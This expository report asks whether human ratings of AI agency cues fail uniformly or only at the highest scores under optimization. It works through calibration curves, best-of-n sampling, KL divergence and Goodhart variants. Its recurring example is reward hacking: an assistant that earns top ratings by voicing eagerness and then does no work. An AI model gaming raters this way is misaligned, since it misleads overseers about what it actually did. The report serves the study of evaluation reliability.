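# Do human-rated signs of AI agency lose their validity gradually or at the extremes under optimization?

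## Judging agency from visible signs, and what training does to the signs

People judge whether other people, animals and, increasingly, AI systems have goals mostly by watching how they behave. Researchers sometimes use these judgments as a measurement. A person reads what a system wrote and did, then scores how much it seems to have goals and pursue them. This score is an *agency rating*. The features the person bases it on, such as talk of wanting something or trying again after a failure, are *agency cues*.

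*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI assistant roughly as an artificial agent that plans and carries out sequences of actions for a user through ordinary language. Suppose two such assistants are each copying a company's customer records into a new database. Both write "I want to get this finished for you today", and a rater gives each of them 8 out of 10. Then an administrator withdraws the password they both use. One assistant asks for a new password, resumes the copying and checks at the end that no record is missing. The other repeats that it wants to finish, but stops working.

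The 8 was about right for the assistant that carried on and too high for the one that stopped. An occasional mistake like this does little harm, but it matters more once a developer trains or selects systems for the things that impress raters. Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people aim at it, suggests that the ratings will then become worse evidence. The law does not determine whether ratings lose a similar share of their information at every level, so that a 5 and an 8 are both less informative than before, or keep working for most systems and fail only among the highest scores.

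### What observers go by

The classic evidence on agency cues comes from Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944). They made a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. When they asked 34 undergraduate women to write down what happened, one described geometry and the other 33 described animate beings, nearly always people (two saw birds). Of those 33, 19 wrote a connected story. In another group of 36, whom the experimenters told to read the figures as persons, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it. A further group saw the film backwards, and all but two still described human actions, although their stories varied much more. Later animations, which *When shapes are more than shapes* reviews, produce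 similar effects with other shapes in 13 to 23 seconds.

Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the movement produced which impression, and deliberately left aside whether their viewers were right. Almost all the viewers saw the same character in a piece of cardboard, which shows that raters can agree nearly perfectly and all be wrong.

Infants use a more demanding test. They judge whether a movement is an efficient way to reach a goal. In the standard set-up, an infant watches a shape travel towards another object and jump on the way. The infant treats reaching the object as the shape's goal only if there is a barrier under the jump. *Teleological understanding of actions* (Csibra and Gergely) reports evidence of this from about six months of age. Experimenters test it by changing the scene, because an infant who has attributed the goal expects the shape to take whatever route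 is now most efficient. Infants also attribute goals to boxes, balls and computer-animated figures, even without seeing how they began to move, though varied behaviour seems to help. *Teleological reasoning in infancy* (Gergely and Csibra, 2003) describes this as relating the action, the end state and the constraints of the situation to one another, which requires no idea of a mind.

Language models offer a different set of cues, which Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, sort into perceptual, linguistic, behavioural and cognitive. Perceptual cues, such as faces and avatars, matter little for an assistant that only writes. Linguistic cues include saying "I", and Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives*, add phrases such as "I think" and "I feel". Statements of desire also fit here. Behavioural cues include pursuing a goal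 unprompted, and persistence fits with these. Cognitive cues include planning, reflection and self-correction. Xiao and colleagues stress that such signs can appear without the capacity they suggest, and that designers can make them stronger or weaker.

The cues differ in how much a system has to do to show them. A system can say it wants to finish in a dozen words, and it can write a plan in a paragraph without anyone having to carry it out. Working around an obstacle it wasn't told about takes much more, which is one reason to think the cue infants use will be harder to produce without agency than the statements adult users read in a chat window.

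### Why a cue can stop working

In the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, an observer uses cues to infer something they can't observe directly. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* illustrates the model with judging a stranger's age. The correlation between a cue, such as grey hair, and the person's real age is the cue's *ecological validity*. The correlation between the cue and the observer's judgement is *cue utilization*, and the match between judgement and real age is *achievement*. (Psychologists today mostly use "ecological validity" for something else, which *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* criticizes; this report uses Brunswik's sense.) When people rate an AI's agency, they are judging goal-directedness, the cues include talk of wanting things, and the rating is their judgement.

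The correlation between a cue and a property is specific to a population and its setting, which *Probabilistic functionalism as a limiting condition for robustness* calls an "ecology". Grey hair is a fair guide to age where nobody dyes their hair. Once dye becomes cheap, the correlation drops, and observers who still rely on hair colour make worse guesses even though their eyesight and reasoning haven't changed.

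Something similar has happened to language. Until recently, nearly every fluent statement of a wish came from a person, who usually had the wish or a reason to fake it. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that language models disrupt the practical association between linguistic and cognitive abilities, and that people may respond to a program as if it had a mind even when they know it is a program. They call this effect *linguistic pareidolia*, after the tendency to see faces in clouds.

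Talk of wanting may still be a valid cue among language models. Nobody can tell in advance, but models that write such sentences might also work harder at their tasks. However, the validity that people learned from observing other people may not hold for models, and a validity measured among models may not hold once a developer starts to train for the cue. Each new way of producing the sign creates a new ecology, in which somebody has to measure the correlation again.

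### A target that does not depend on raters

Measuring the signs' validity requires a target that one can establish without asking the raters. The target here is *goal-directedness*, meaning how far a system acts to bring about an outcome even as conditions change. The term describes behaviour and does not imply feelings or consciousness.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the idea a causal form by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe reduces the flow of water very well, but it would do nothing different in a wider pipe, so it is not an agent. The paper's worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse lands on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite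 side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1, so going right finds it 70% of the time and going left 30%. If the cheese probabilities are swapped and the mouse learns of the change, switching to the left shows that it was choosing its side because of the cheese, while continuing to go right shows that its earlier success was luck.

Kenton and colleagues accept an awkward consequence of this test. If someone alters a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat carries on as before, so it is not an agent by itself, though the thermostat and its designers together may be. They say the same of most policies produced by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because the policy stays fixed once training ends. A language model is a less clear case. Its weights stay fixed too, but a tester can describe the new situation in the prompt,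 or let the model run into it, and see whether it adapts.

Ratings come in degrees, so the target should as well. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses the capabilities it has towards a goal it has been given. They set models to work on building towers from simulated blocks, whose heights the models can measure only with noise. They first test each skill separately, then calculate how well the model would do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compare:

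goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its skills − random result)

Suppose random choice gives towers of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's skill would give 17 cm, and the model builds a tower of 16 cm. The model then scores 0.5. A model with little skill still scores 1 if it uses all of it, so the score separates goal-directedness from ability. Most of the models that Everitt and colleagues queried in March and April 2025 scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements before building. Those models are now old, and the method matters more here than the scores.

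The same study shows how a familiar cue, persistence, can mislead. In one task, the tower collapses at a preset height and the model can rebuild it or give up. Everitt and colleagues treat trying again as a natural sign of goal-directedness. In another, they count how many measurements a model takes before it settles on an estimate, but they warn that a language model can get stuck in a loop, repeating the same output. A rater who sees forty measurements may therefore mistake such a loop for persistence.

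Changing the surroundings helps to tell these apart. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, steer through small grid mazes towards a goal square. Rotating or mirroring the maze, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference to its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Most of the model's behaviour was directed at the goal, but some was directed at the key even when it was useless, which a rater who saw only the version with the door could not have detected.

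Tests of this kind also have weaknesses. Arghal and colleagues point out that a failure may come from lack of ability, and that a system with other goals might behave well in a test because doing so serves those goals. Partly for this reason, they also examine the model's internal activations. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that a tester has to name the goal first, and that any goal has many versions (this piece of cheese, any cheese, anything that stops hunger). In a maze that contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. Goal-directedness is therefore always relative to a stated outcome (in the running example, a complete copy of the customer records), and a test only estimates it. The comparison with raters mainly requires a test that doesn't rely on the same cues they do.

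Someone who thinks agency is wholly a matter of interpretation will deny that the ratings have an independent target. Rajcic and Søgaard do so, concluding that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) might lead a reader to do the same, since it argues that any attribution of agency rests on an arbitrary choice of reference frame. For people who hold this view, the remaining question is whether a high rating still predicts what the system will do when conditions change, and whether training for high ratings makes those predictions less reliable.

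*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) defines a formal measure based on how well we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it is optimizing some stated quantity.

### Approval training and how to measure its pressure

Developers turn a text predictor into an assistant partly by *approval training*. In its common form, people compare two or more of the model's answers to a request and say which they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The larger the gap between two answers' scores, the higher the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one. The developer then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it answered before this training.

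The raters in this process seldom answer questions about agency. They choose the answer they prefer, so training affects agency cues only to the extent that the cues influence that choice. Some raters may like an assistant that sounds keen to finish the job, while others may dislike a program that claims to want things. Training could therefore strengthen or weaken the cues, and only measurement can show what it has done. Ferrario and colleagues note a commercial motive for adding more cues, since human-like design can help engagement and retention. They also report a meta-analysis in which such cues had a small positive effect on users' social responses, though the effect varied considerably between settings. A developer could also select for the agency rating itself. This case is simpler to reason about, and the two accounts of where ratings fail apply to it most directly.

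The simplest way to apply *optimization pressure* is *best-of-n* sampling, which requires no training. One draws *n* outputs from the same system, scores them and keeps the highest-scoring one. On average, that output is at the *n*/(*n* + 1) quantile of the system's outputs ranked by score, so the best of 16 is at about the 94th percentile.

To compare best-of-n with training, researchers ask how far each has moved the system's outputs from their starting distribution. The usual yardstick is *KL divergence*. For each output, take the probability under the new system, divide it by the probability under the old one and take the logarithm; the average of that logarithm over the new system's outputs is the KL divergence. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that nothing has changed. For best-of-n there is a neat formula:

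KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

To derive the formula, let *u* be the rank of an output's score, running from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. In the original system every value of *u* is equally likely. The best of *n* draws falls below *u* only if all *n* do, which has probability *u*^*n*, so the winner's rank has density *n* *u*^(*n*−1). KL is the average under best-of-n of the logarithm of that density, log *n* + (*n* − 1) log *u*. The average of log *u* is −1/*n*, so KL is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This is exact only if two draws can never tie on score. A language model can produce the same output twice, so for real systems the formula gives an upper limit, which is close to the true value as long as ties among the *n* draws are rare.

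This formula puts the best of 4 at 0.64 nats from the starting point, the best of 16 at 1.84, the best of 100 at 3.62 and the best of 1,000 at 5.91. Once *n* is large, each tenfold increase in sampling adds only about 2.3 nats. Training can go much further than is practical with sampling. It can also increase KL through changes unrelated to the score, such as a new formatting habit, so equal KL does not always mean equal pressure on the cue.

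### The model's mistakes and the raters' mistakes

Approval training with a reward model stands two steps away from goal-directedness, and each step has its own error. Write *R* for the score that a reward model gives when it has learned to predict agency ratings, *M* for the rating that people would give, and *G* for goal-directedness, all on one scale. Then:

*R* = *M* + reward-model error

*M* = *G* + rater error

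*Reward-model error* is the difference between the reward model's scores and the ratings people would give. If the reward model gives a string of repeated exclamations a 9 and any person who read it would give it a 2, the reward model is off by 7. *Rater error* is the difference between people's ratings and the true level of the property they are trying to judge. The assistant that said it wanted to finish and then stopped got an 8 from its rater. If its goal-directedness deserved a 3, the rating was 5 too high, and a reward model that matched the rater exactly would be too high by the same amount.

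Researchers normally measure a reward model's error against human judgement. They ask how far they can push the model's score before people stop agreeing that the outputs are good. When the target is agency, the human rating is itself a proxy, and its accuracy is in doubt.

The usual remedies, more human comparisons and a larger reward model, can bring *R* closer to *M* but do not bring *M* closer to *G*. If a developer dropped the reward model and had people score every candidate in a best-of-n draw, there would be no reward-model error, but the selection would still favour outputs that people overrate. Adding raters averages out individual quirks but not shared mistakes, such as that of the 33 viewers who saw living things in Heider and Simmel's cardboard shapes. A reward model that happened to give less weight than its raters do to warm talk of wanting would predict their ratings less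 accurately but would predict goal-directedness better.

Experiments on reward models bear on agency ratings only by analogy. They show what happens when someone optimizes against a learned model that imperfectly copies human judgments. Their results apply to people who imperfectly judge goal-directedness only if the raters' mistakes are distributed similarly and respond similarly to optimization, and that needs separate evidence.

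## What it means for a cue to lose its validity

Validity can be measured in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about where ratings fail, even when every output in a large set has been rated and tested for goal-directedness. One measure is the correlation between rating and goal-directedness among the highly rated outputs. Another is the average goal-directedness of all outputs with a given rating, such as 8. A third is the average goal-directedness of the outputs selected by some optimization pressure, such as best-of-16 sampling.

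### Three measures of one set of ratings

In the simplest case, the rater's error is independent of the target, goal-directedness *G*. Suppose both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The rating *M* = *G* + error then has variance 2.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies this model for any amount of error. The correlation between rating and target over all outputs is 1/√(1 + *r*), where *r* is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the target. Here *r* is 1, so the correlation is 0.71.

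Target and error have the same distribution, so on average they contribute equally to any rating. Outputs rated 2 have an average target of 1, and outputs rated 4 have an average target of 2. Each extra point of rating adds half a point to the average target, both in the middle of the scale and at the top.

The correlation within a selected group behaves quite differently:

| Outputs considered | Correlation of rating and target | Target gained per extra rating point | Average target |
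|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Top half by rating | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 0.38 | 0.50 | 1.24 |
| Top 1% | 0.30 | 0.50 | 1.88 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.38 |

The column after the correlations suggests that the ratings have the same fault everywhere. The last column supports this, since the average target keeps rising as selection gets stricter and is always 71% of what equally strict selection on the target itself would achieve. The correlations alone would suggest that the ratings work well overall and fail among the highest scores.

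The correlation falls because the highest ratings are so close together. Outputs with the same rating still differ in their target, with a variance of 0.5 at every rating. Over the whole set, differences in rating add another 0.5. They therefore account for half of the total variance, and the correlation is the square root of that share, 0.71. Within the top 1%, the ratings have less than a tenth of their variance over the whole set, so they add only about 0.05. That is about 9% of the total, which gives a correlation of 0.30. Psychologists call this *range restriction*. For the same reason, entrance exam scores can predict grades poorly among the students a university admitted, even if the exam sorted the applicants well.

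El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that in the normal case this correlation goes to zero as the selected group shrinks, but extremely slowly. Their formula describes the limit and isn't accurate for groups as large as the top 1%, where it would give 0.44. They call it a weak Goodhart's law when the correlation among the top ratings is near zero, and a strong one when it is negative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds "benign" for cases, including the normal one, where the correlation goes to zero but the expected target still climbs towards its maximum. It also redefines "weak" and "strong" in terms of the expected target, so the same ratings can count as weak under the earlier definition and benign under the later one.

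The within-group correlation shows how far to trust a rating when choosing between two outputs that are both near the top. But it falls in the same way whether or not raters behave differently at the top, so it can't be used to locate a failure. The expected target at a given rating is better for that, and it is the easiest way to define the two kinds of breakdown. In a *uniform breakdown*, the rating's information about the target shrinks by a similar proportion at every score level. In a *tail-concentrated breakdown*, the rating stays informative over most of its range and fails only among the highest scores. The normal case is a uniform breakdown.

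### The calibration curve

Rating scales are somewhat arbitrary, since one rater's 8 may be another's 6, so it helps to replace each rating with its rank *u*, from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The *calibration curve* Q(*u*) is the average target value among outputs at rank *u*. If the ratings were perfect, Q would be the curve from ranking the outputs on the target itself. A uniform breakdown flattens that whole curve, while a tail-concentrated one leaves most of it unchanged and bends or breaks it near *u* = 1.

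The calibration curve determines exactly what best-of-n will deliver. The winner of *n* draws has a rank with density *n* *u*^(*n*−1), as in the derivation of the KL formula, so the average target of the winner is

V(*n*) = ∫ Q(*u*) *n* *u*^(*n*−1) d*u*, with *u* running from 0 to 1.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) write the identity this way in *Whether or Where?* They describe it as standard and credit the approach to Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. The identity links two of the measures by converting the expected target at each rank into the average target at each pressure. As *n* grows, the weight *n* *u*^(*n*−1) moves towards the top ranks, so the rest of the curve matters less.

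The formula uses only ranks, so stretching or squeezing the scale does not change V(*n*) as long as the order stays the same. The reason outputs at a given rank have their target values does not matter either. For example, raters who overlook a fault and raters who like it produce the same V(*n*) if they produce the same Q.

### A defect in the top 1%

Suppose target scores run from 0 to 1, and Q(*u*) = *u* up to the 99th percentile and 0 above it. In the example of the two assistants copying customer records, the top 1% might be replies in which the assistant writes so movingly about wanting to finish the job that raters give it the highest marks, but then copies nothing. Below the top 1%, a higher rating reliably means a more goal-directed assistant.

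The integral gives V(*n*) = *n*/(*n* + 1) × 0.99^(*n*+1). The table compares this with V(*n*) for perfect ratings, where Q(*u*) = *u* throughout, and for ratings with a uniform breakdown, where Q(*u*) = 0.25 + 0.5*u*, so each step up in rank brings half the gain it should.

| *n* | Chance that the winner is in the top 1% | V(*n*), perfect ratings | V(*n*), uniform breakdown | V(*n*), defect in the top 1% |
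|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 30 | 26% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| 300 | 95% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

The calibration curve of the defective ratings drops abruptly at the 99th percentile, but the average target rises and then falls smoothly as optimization pressure increases. At *n* = 10, the defective ratings do better than the uniformly weakened ones. A developer comparing the two at that pressure would choose the defective ratings, which fail almost completely at higher pressure.

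The overall correlation would also mislead the developer. With the defect, the correlation between rank and target is 0.94 if every output has exactly the average target for its rank. In the normal case it was only 0.71, even though the average target keeps rising with rank all the way to the top.

Khalaf and colleagues built a similar defect into a more realistic set of outputs. They had Pythia-1.4B, a small open language model, write 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt, and scored them with a reward model. They then assigned each response a made-up true value, which equalled the score for most responses but fell as the score rose among the top-scoring ones. The average true value of the best-of-n winner rose and then fell as *n* increased. Even when the defect covered only the top 5%, a gentler form of selection, which sometimes keeps a response other than the highest-scoring one,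 beat best-of-n by about 10% from around *n* = 50 onwards. The responses and scores were real, but the researchers added the defect by hand, so the experiment shows what such a defect would do but not how common it is.

*Tail Competition* offers an example without any cliff. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats problems with right and wrong answers, and supposes that the scores of each kind follow a normal distribution. If right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, best-of-n first improves and then gets worse, because the very highest scores increasingly belong to wrong answers. The paper gives a rough formula for the number of draws at which the best wrong answer catches up with the best right one:

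exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

With means 1 apart and standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, this is about 260. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5 instead, it is about 7. So a modest increase in how erratically the rater scores wrong answers can bring a problem that was far beyond the range of a pilot study well within it.

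### Where validity fails and how the failure unfolds

Ratings may lose information at every score level or only at the top. Separately, the average value of the target may change gradually or suddenly as selection gets stronger. A failure at the top does not have to produce a sudden change. In the worked example, ratings fail at the top but the average declines gradually.

Best-of-n can't produce a sudden decline at large *n*, whatever the calibration curve looks like. A draw added to *n* existing ones has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of becoming the new winner, and otherwise the winner stays the same. One extra draw can therefore change the average target by at most 1/(*n* + 1) of its range, which is less than 1% at *n* = 100. Best-of-n smooths out even a sharp drop in the calibration curve, because at each *n* it averages over winners from many ranks.

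Training against a score with a KL penalty smooths the curve in much the same way as best-of-n. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses the ideal result of such training for scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. The trained model's average target is again an average of the calibration curve, but with weights proportional to e^(*u*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. A weaker penalty shifts the weight towards the top. At a KL divergence of 3.62 nats, the same as for best-of-100, the top 1% of ranks gets 64% of the weight, compared with 63% under best-of-100. A defect there should therefore do nearly the same damage under both methods. Real training may behave differently because it responds to the size of a score as well as its rank, and may not reach the ideal result.

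Zhang and colleagues calculated what happens when the score puts the best responses in reverse order. The trained model's win rate against the original one can look acceptable at small KL and then collapse as KL grows. How far it falls depends on which responses score highest. If the reversal affects only the best 10%, the win rate can't fall below 0.9, because even the worst of those responses is better than nine tenths of the original model's. In the worked example, the top 1% were worthless, so the average target value goes to zero. They also found that a score which ranks only the top 10% correctly, and misjudges the rest, brings the win rate close to the best achievable at moderate KL, so ratings could be wrong about nearly all responses and still look excellent under optimization.

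If the average target dropped abruptly during a training run, the likely cause would be the training process, such as the model suddenly switching to a new way of earning high ratings. The drop alone would not show whether the ratings had been wrong at every level or only at the top.

### When more selection can do harm

An extra draw matters only if it beats the current best. Gui and colleagues use this to work out what it is worth:

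V(*n* + 1) − V(*n*) = ∫ *u*^*n* (1 − *u*) dQ(*u*)

Here *u*^*n* is the probability that the first *n* draws all rank below *u*, and 1 − *u* is the probability that the new draw ranks above it. Their product is the probability that the new draw moves the highest rank from below *u* to above it, and dQ(*u*) is the change in the target at that rank. The product is largest at *u* = *n*/(*n* + 1), so the effect of about the hundredth draw depends mostly on the calibration curve around the 99th percentile.

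If Q never decreases, no term in this sum is negative, so more draws never hurt on average. This is the simplest part of what Gui and colleagues call *shape transfer*, the theorem that V(*n*) can't have more turning points than Q. Best-of-n can decline only if the calibration curve turns down somewhere. If the curve rises to a single peak and then falls all the way to the top rank, V(*n*) also rises and then falls. If the errors are independent of the target, whether Q turns down depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A uniform breakdown that only flattens a rising curve, however severe, therefore makes best-of-n selection less useful but can't produce overoptimization.

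A decline in V(*n*) is thus evidence that some higher-rated outputs are worse than some lower-rated ones. But V(*n*) may not decline even when such outputs exist, because averaging can hide a small dip in the middle of Q.

Khalaf and colleagues make a stronger claim, that V(*n*) has at most one turning point for any target with a limited range, but there are counterexamples. If Q(*u*) is *u* up to rank 0.9, 0 from there to 0.999, and 1 above that, V(*n*) reaches 0.50 at *n* = 3, falls to 0.05 at *n* = 40 and rises to 0.95 at *n* = 3,000. Gui and colleagues' theorem allows this because this Q turns twice. They also point out that averaging over easy and hard requests can produce a curve with several turns. So V(*n*) may rise again after it declines.

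The position of the peak is an unreliable guide to where the defect lies. Gui and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that a peak at *n* reflects a turn in Q near rank *n*/(*n* + 1). In the worked example, V(*n*) peaks equally at *n* = 9 and *n* = 10, so the rule points to about the 90th percentile, but Q turns at the 99th. With ten draws, the winner comes from the top 1% only about a tenth of the time, but the drop there is deep enough to outweigh the remaining gains from further draws. Someone who saw performance turn down after ten draws might well conclude that the ratings were unreliable over a wide range, when they were perfect for 99% of outputs.

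### What low pressure can't reveal

Gui and colleagues also put a limit on how much a defect can show at low pressure. Take two calibration curves that agree except in the top fraction *d* of ranks. Their average targets after best-of-n can differ by at most the range of the target multiplied by

1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

which is the probability that at least one of the *n* draws falls in the top fraction *d*, and is never more than *nd*. They call this the *invisible tails* lemma. The defect stays nearly invisible until *n* approaches 1/*d*.

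Suppose one reply in a thousand earns the highest rating only because it talks about wanting things. A developer who picks the best of 16 replies has a 1.6% chance of drawing such a reply, so even if it were worthless, it would lower the average target by at most 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1. Few pilot studies could detect that. With 1,000 draws, the chance of drawing one rises to 63%. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) simulates a case with the same structure by raising the scores of a few low-quality actions that the starting policy rarely takes. As the number of draws grows, the selected action's score keeps climbing, but if the scores are wrong enough, its true value peaks and then declines.

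A coarse rating scale offers some protection because it limits how much optimization pressure anyone can apply. Suppose raters in the worked example use whole numbers from 1 to 10 and give a 10 to the top 5% of outputs. If best-of-n picks at random among tied winners, it can't single out the worthless 1%. As *n* grows, the average target approaches 0.78, the average over that top 5%, instead of falling to zero. A reward model trained on the same ratings usually gives finer scores that break these ties, and the protection disappears if it ranks the worthless outputs above the other 10s.

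No amount of testing at low pressure rules out a later failure. Gui and colleagues prove that for any calibration curve and any largest tested *n*, another curve gives almost the same results at every *n* up to that point, but its average target eventually returns to that of an unselected output. The two curves differ only at the very top, in a range too narrow for the tests to detect. If the average target rises up to *n* = 256, it could therefore keep rising steadily afterwards or lose everything gained from selection.

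A better check is to measure the top of the calibration curve directly. A tester could collect ratings for 3,000 outputs, then run the more demanding test of goal-directedness, such as withdrawing the password halfway through the job, only on the 30 highest-rated outputs (the top 1%) and a random sample for comparison. This would reveal a defect like the one in the worked example without first training or selecting a system under high pressure. It would still reveal very little about the top 0.01%, since 3,000 outputs would probably include none from that range.

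## Regressional and extremal Goodhart

Regressional and extremal Goodhart are two explanations of why ratings lose information, while uniform and tail-concentrated breakdown describe where they lose it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) imagine someone who cares about a goal *G*, can see only a proxy *M*, and keeps every option whose *M* is above some threshold. In *regressional Goodhart*, selecting for high *M* also selects for noise, so the chosen options are worse than their scores suggest. In *extremal Goodhart*, the chosen options are so unlike ordinary ones that the usual relation between *M* and *G* no longer holds. They also describe causal Goodhart, in which intervening on the proxy breaks its link to the goal, and adversarial Goodhart, in which another agent with different goals undermines the proxy.

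*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares regressional Goodhart to interpolation and extremal Goodhart to extrapolation. Someone who has tested many assistants rated between 3 and 8 can estimate the goal-directedness of another rated 6 from similar cases. The estimate will be imperfect because the ratings are noisy, which is the regressional problem. The extremal problem arises with an assistant rated 10, because there are no similar cases and the estimate depends on a guess about how the pattern continues.

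Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse of the statistical relation between a proxy and the goal. The simplest regressional case fits this definition badly, because the relation is the same at a rating of 9 as at a rating of 5. The error is to assume that an output rated 9 has a goal-directedness of 9.

### A constant discount

The size of the shortfall follows from a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove in an appendix. For outputs with rating *m*,

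expected *G* = mean *G* + (*m* − mean *G* − mean error) × Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(error))

The bracket is how far the rating is from the average rating. The fraction is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences in goal-directedness. The formula assumes that *G* is normally distributed and that the error is independent of *G*. It is exact if the error is also normal, and a close approximation if the error stays within a narrow band around its mean.

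When *G* and *M* are jointly normal, the expected value of *G* given *M* is a straight line in *M* whose slope is their covariance divided by the variance of *M*. Since *M* = *G* + error and the error is independent of *G*, the slope is Var(*G*) / (Var(*G*) + Var(error)).

Suppose assistants have an average goal-directedness of 5 on a ten-point scale, with a variance of 3, and the raters' errors average zero, with a variance of 1. (This is approximate, because scores on a bounded scale can't be exactly normally distributed.) The fraction is then 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Assistants rated 9 have an average goal-directedness of 8, those rated 6 have 5.75, and those rated 2 have 2.75. At each rating, average goal-directedness is a quarter closer to 5 than the rating is, so high ratings are too high on average and low ratings are too low.

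The fraction is positive whenever assistants differ in goal-directedness, so under these assumptions expected goal-directedness never falls as ratings rise. A developer who picks the highest-rated assistant will, on average, get one that is less goal-directed than its rating suggests, but has no better choice using the ratings alone.

Independence alone does not guarantee this. Demski and Garrabrant describe a normally distributed quantity with variance 1 and a measurement that is always off by 10, upwards or downwards with equal probability. A reading of 8 almost certainly means a true value of −2 with an error of +10, while a reading of −8 means a true value of 2 with an error of −10, so the lower reading indicates the better option. The formula would treat nearly all the variation as noise and keep about 1% of each difference in score, but someone who knew how the errors arose could recover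 the true values almost perfectly.

### Correcting the ratings

A rater who knows the error variance can apply the discount in advance and report 8 instead of 9. Statisticians call this *shrinkage*, because it pulls every estimate towards the average. Demski and Garrabrant recommend the general version, a Bayes estimate, which combines the score with prior knowledge of how the target varies. In the ten-point example, assistants with a corrected rating of 8 average 8 on the target, no matter how strongly someone selected for the rating, as long as they used nothing else to select.

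If every rating has the same error variance, this correction improves the forecast but doesn't change which assistant ranks highest. It can improve the choice when some ratings are more reliable than others. Suppose a hurried rater with an error variance of 9 gives one assistant a 9, and a careful rater with an error variance of 1 gives another an 8. The corrected ratings are 6 and 7.25, so the second assistant is the better choice.

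Agreement between raters is a poor way to estimate the error variance. The covariance between two raters' scores equals the variance of goal-directedness plus the variance of their shared mistakes, and the two can't be separated using the scores alone. Estimating the error variance requires testing a sample of assistants, for instance by withdrawing their passwords halfway through the job.

The discount also has to be up to date. Suppose a developer measures the fraction as 0.75, then trains for high agency ratings. The trained outputs express purpose in many new ways that have little to do with what the assistant does, and the error variance rises from 1 to 6. If nothing else changes, the fraction drops to a third, and a rating of 8 now indicates an average goal-directedness of 6, while the old discount still gives 7.25.

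The developer could notice that the variance of the ratings had risen from 4 to 9. But the same increase would occur if training had made some assistants much more goal-directed than others, raising the variance of the target from 3 to 8 and leaving the error unchanged. The right fraction would then be 0.89, and the old correction would be too severe. The developer can't tell from the ratings alone which of these happened.

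A shift in variance can also look like a failure at the extremes. In the first scenario, an output rated 8 before training has an expected goal-directedness of 7.25, while one rated 8.5 after training has an expected goal-directedness of 6.17. Within each stage, outputs with higher ratings still have higher expected goal-directedness, but a plot that pools the stages could show a decline at the highest ratings. Best-of-n sampling avoids this confusion because all the draws come from one unchanged system.

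Shrinkage therefore works as long as someone keeps measuring the error with tests of goal-directedness. Demski and Garrabrant make the more general point that a Bayes estimate can be trusted only if the prior assigns some probability to what is actually true, a condition called *realizability*. A correction that assumes a fixed error variance fails this condition when training changes the variance. A more flexible model could allow for the change, but it would still need data from after training to estimate its size.

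### Beyond the observed range

Answer length is an example of extremal Goodhart. Gao and colleagues suppose that longer answers are always better in the data used to train a reward model, so the model learns to score longer answers higher. Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, and at some point extra length stops improving them. They report that, in practice, optimized models wrote very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

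An invented example shows how a good fit can mislead. Let *x* be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and suppose its true quality is *x* − *x*²/20. Answers of 100, 200 and 300 words then have qualities of 0.95, 1.80 and 2.55. A straight line fitted to these points misses none of them by more than 0.04, and it rises by 0.8 per hundred words. For an answer of 2,000 words, the line predicts a quality of about 16, but the true quality is zero, down from a peak of 5 at 1,000 words.

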